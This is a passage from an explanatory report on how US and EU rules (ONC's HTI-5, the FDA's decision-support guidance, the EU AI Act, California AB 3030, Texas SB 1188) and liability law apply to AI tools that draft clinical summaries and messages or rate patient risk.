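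The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost. Hospitals are also unlikely to see lower prices. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's assumption that developers will invest the money rather than "directly reduce costs on their end users".

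Developers may keep publishing the attributes, and a hospital can require them by contract when it buys the tool and at each update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. Some commenters warned that developers could charge extra for features they no longer have to provide.

The nondiscrimination rule does not replace what HTI-5 removes, because it puts the duty on hospitals. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) linked the new requirements to information that would help clinicians comply with the rule, and urged them to tell their leadership and developers to "show me the source attributes!" Hospitals will keep the duty after December 28, but developers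 of certified software will no longer have to supply that information.

Monitoring also becomes the hospital's job. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which outputs their staff reverse, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorize treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the approval rate to 84%. If the reviewers withdrew none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The public knows this only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. A reversal rate can't show whether the AI or the reviewers were right, but one this high would give a hospital good reason to investigate.

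### When software is not a medical device

ONC's reliance on the FDA leaves a gap, because Congress exempted much decision support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must support healthcare professionals or give them recommendations. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations to make diagnosis or treatment decisions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, no matter how much of its reasoning it displays.

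The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The agency revised this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with another version on January 29. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the agency made the first revision without seeking public comment. They also point out that the FDA's commissioner presented that revision as promoting innovation in AI, although its text does not mention AI.

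According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, patient population, and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This is meant to show that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The source attributes included much of the same information. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation therefore still has a reason to write it down, though the guidance is not binding and developers usually judge for themselves whether their products qualify.

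In its January revision, the FDA takes the position that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently if the decision is time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency previously excluded software for such decisions under a different criterion, so the practical result is much the same. National Law Review reports that the agency also considers how automated the software is. The FDA has not said which decisions count as time-critical.

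The term seems to refer to the decision, such as whether a patient is having a stroke, and not to the clinician's workload. Emily may have 60 messages to get through in a shift, none requiring a decision within minutes, and still have no time to review the basis of any rating. The exemption depends on whether the software enables a professional to review its basis, but the physicians in Biro's experiment had the patient's message in front of them and still missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts.

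The test could have different results for different parts of Talk2Care. The dashboard shows the whole conversation beside the summary, so Emily can review the basis for the summary. The risk dot is harder to defend because, although she can read the same conversation, a developer who had only written a prompt would have no validation to describe. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so it would not cover the assistant that questions John. If that assistant met the definition of a device, the FDA's ordinary policies would apply to it.

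### Europe's rules for developers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design against the risk of overreliance. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, the "deployer", which can confuse readers in healthcare.

The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software whose output informs diagnosis or treatment usually meets this test, so a risk rating like Talk2Care's would probably qualify if its maker intended it for such decisions. A tool that only condenses a record may not be a medical device. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

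None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, they start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for medical devices.

Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that the hospital can understand. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This is close to the first part of the specimen warning, but the article does not require developers to count omissions separately from fabrications. The developer gives the instructions to the hospital, which then has to get them to Emily.

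Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Qazi's first trial suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. Because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", a hospital could reasonably ask a developer how it knows that they can. The article does not require the developer to answer with a measured catch rate.

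Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list doesn't include time, but a nurse hardly seems to have the necessary support if her schedule allows one hour for two hours of checking. Staff could use that argument to seek protected time for review, though a court or regulator would have to accept it.

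The AI Act requires less disclosure to patients than to hospitals. Article 50 generally requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system, so John would have to be told that the voice asking about his knee is a machine. Article 26(11) requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for uses the Act lists. A hospital would have to tell emergency department patients when software triages them. If Talk2Care's dot were high-risk only because it was a medical device, Article 26(11) would not require anyone to tell John that a model had rated him.

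### What patients must be told in California and Texas

California's AB 3030 covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health. A clinic that sends one must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed or certified healthcare professional has read and reviewed.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, which may well protect patients more than a notice would. But the statute sets no standard for how carefully that person must read. A physician who skimmed the draft about the child with signs of ketoacidosis and sent it could plausibly claim to have read and reviewed it, and the parents would get no notice. Without a notice, they would have less reason to question the reply, even though they were with the child and might have been the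 last people able to catch the error.

Texas's SB 1188 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, if they review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards. Even after reviewing those records, they must disclose their use of AI to their patients.

The Texas law is also narrower because it covers only diagnostic uses. It would cover a diagnosis suggested by a model, but it might not cover a reply to a patient that a model drafted and a nurse edited. Talk2Care's risk dot is somewhere between the two, so a cautious Texas clinic would tell John about it. California's AB 3030 would not require the clinic to tell him about the dot or the summary, because neither is a message to him.

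Both states' statutes give the reviewing clinician an important role, but neither requires anyone to tell her how often the model is wrong, which she would need to know to perform that role.

### Who may be liable

Suppose a physician signs the invented pneumonia summary with the wrong warfarin dose, and the patient goes home on 5 mg instead of 4 mg and has a serious bleed. In the United States, the patient would usually sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the bleed.

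The physician is the easiest to hold liable, because she adopted the text by signing it and Thursday's note contained the right dose. She could argue that reasonable physicians do not compare every line of a summary with the record. That might persuade a jury if her colleagues testified to it, but courts do not always accept common practice as reasonable care, and reading the latest note before setting a dose takes little effort.

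The hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its employees'. The patient could argue that the hospital bought a tool without testing it, knew about a fault and did not warn staff, or gave them too little time to check the tool's output. If the hospital had found that staff caught only a third of planted errors and still relied on their review, her lawyer would want to show the jury that figure. This gives hospitals an unfortunate reason not to measure how well staff catch errors, although a hospital that never did so could also look careless.

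Suing the developer is harder. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law, and a developer will argue that it warned clinicians to check the output. Courts have long accepted a similar argument from drug makers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing physician. A developer would have a weaker defense if it knew its model often reported old doses as current and offered only a general disclaimer. The contract may also decide whether the hospital or the developer finally pays, since suppliers often limit what a hospital can recover from them.

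Legal scholarship has focused on AI recommendations. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that physicians are safest using AI to confirm the standard care they would have given anyway. Physicians who do this lose much of the benefit of a tool that is sometimes right when they are wrong.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting AI advice to give nonstandard care gave physicians no similar protection. Participants read short written scenarios, without a judge's instructions or arguments from opposing lawyers, so their reactions are only a rough guide to how jurors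 would decide.

This work fits risk ratings and suggested diagnoses better than summaries. The physician who signed the warfarin summary gave a standard drug at a dose she believed her colleagues had ordered. The dispute would be about whether she should have discovered that the summary was false. Few if any courts seem to have decided such a case about a text that an LLM wrote and a clinician reviewed.

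The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, will make claims against developers easier. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If the technical evidence makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely. A developer also cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If a physician failed to notice a wrong dose in an AI-generated summary, the developer's liability to the patient would therefore stay the same, though the developer might later try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

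A patient can use these rights only if she finds out that a model was involved. AB 3030 does not require a California clinic to tell her that AI drafted a message if a physician reviewed it. If the message harmed her, she would probably blame the physician who signed it, and might learn about the software only if her lawyer thought to ask for the records.
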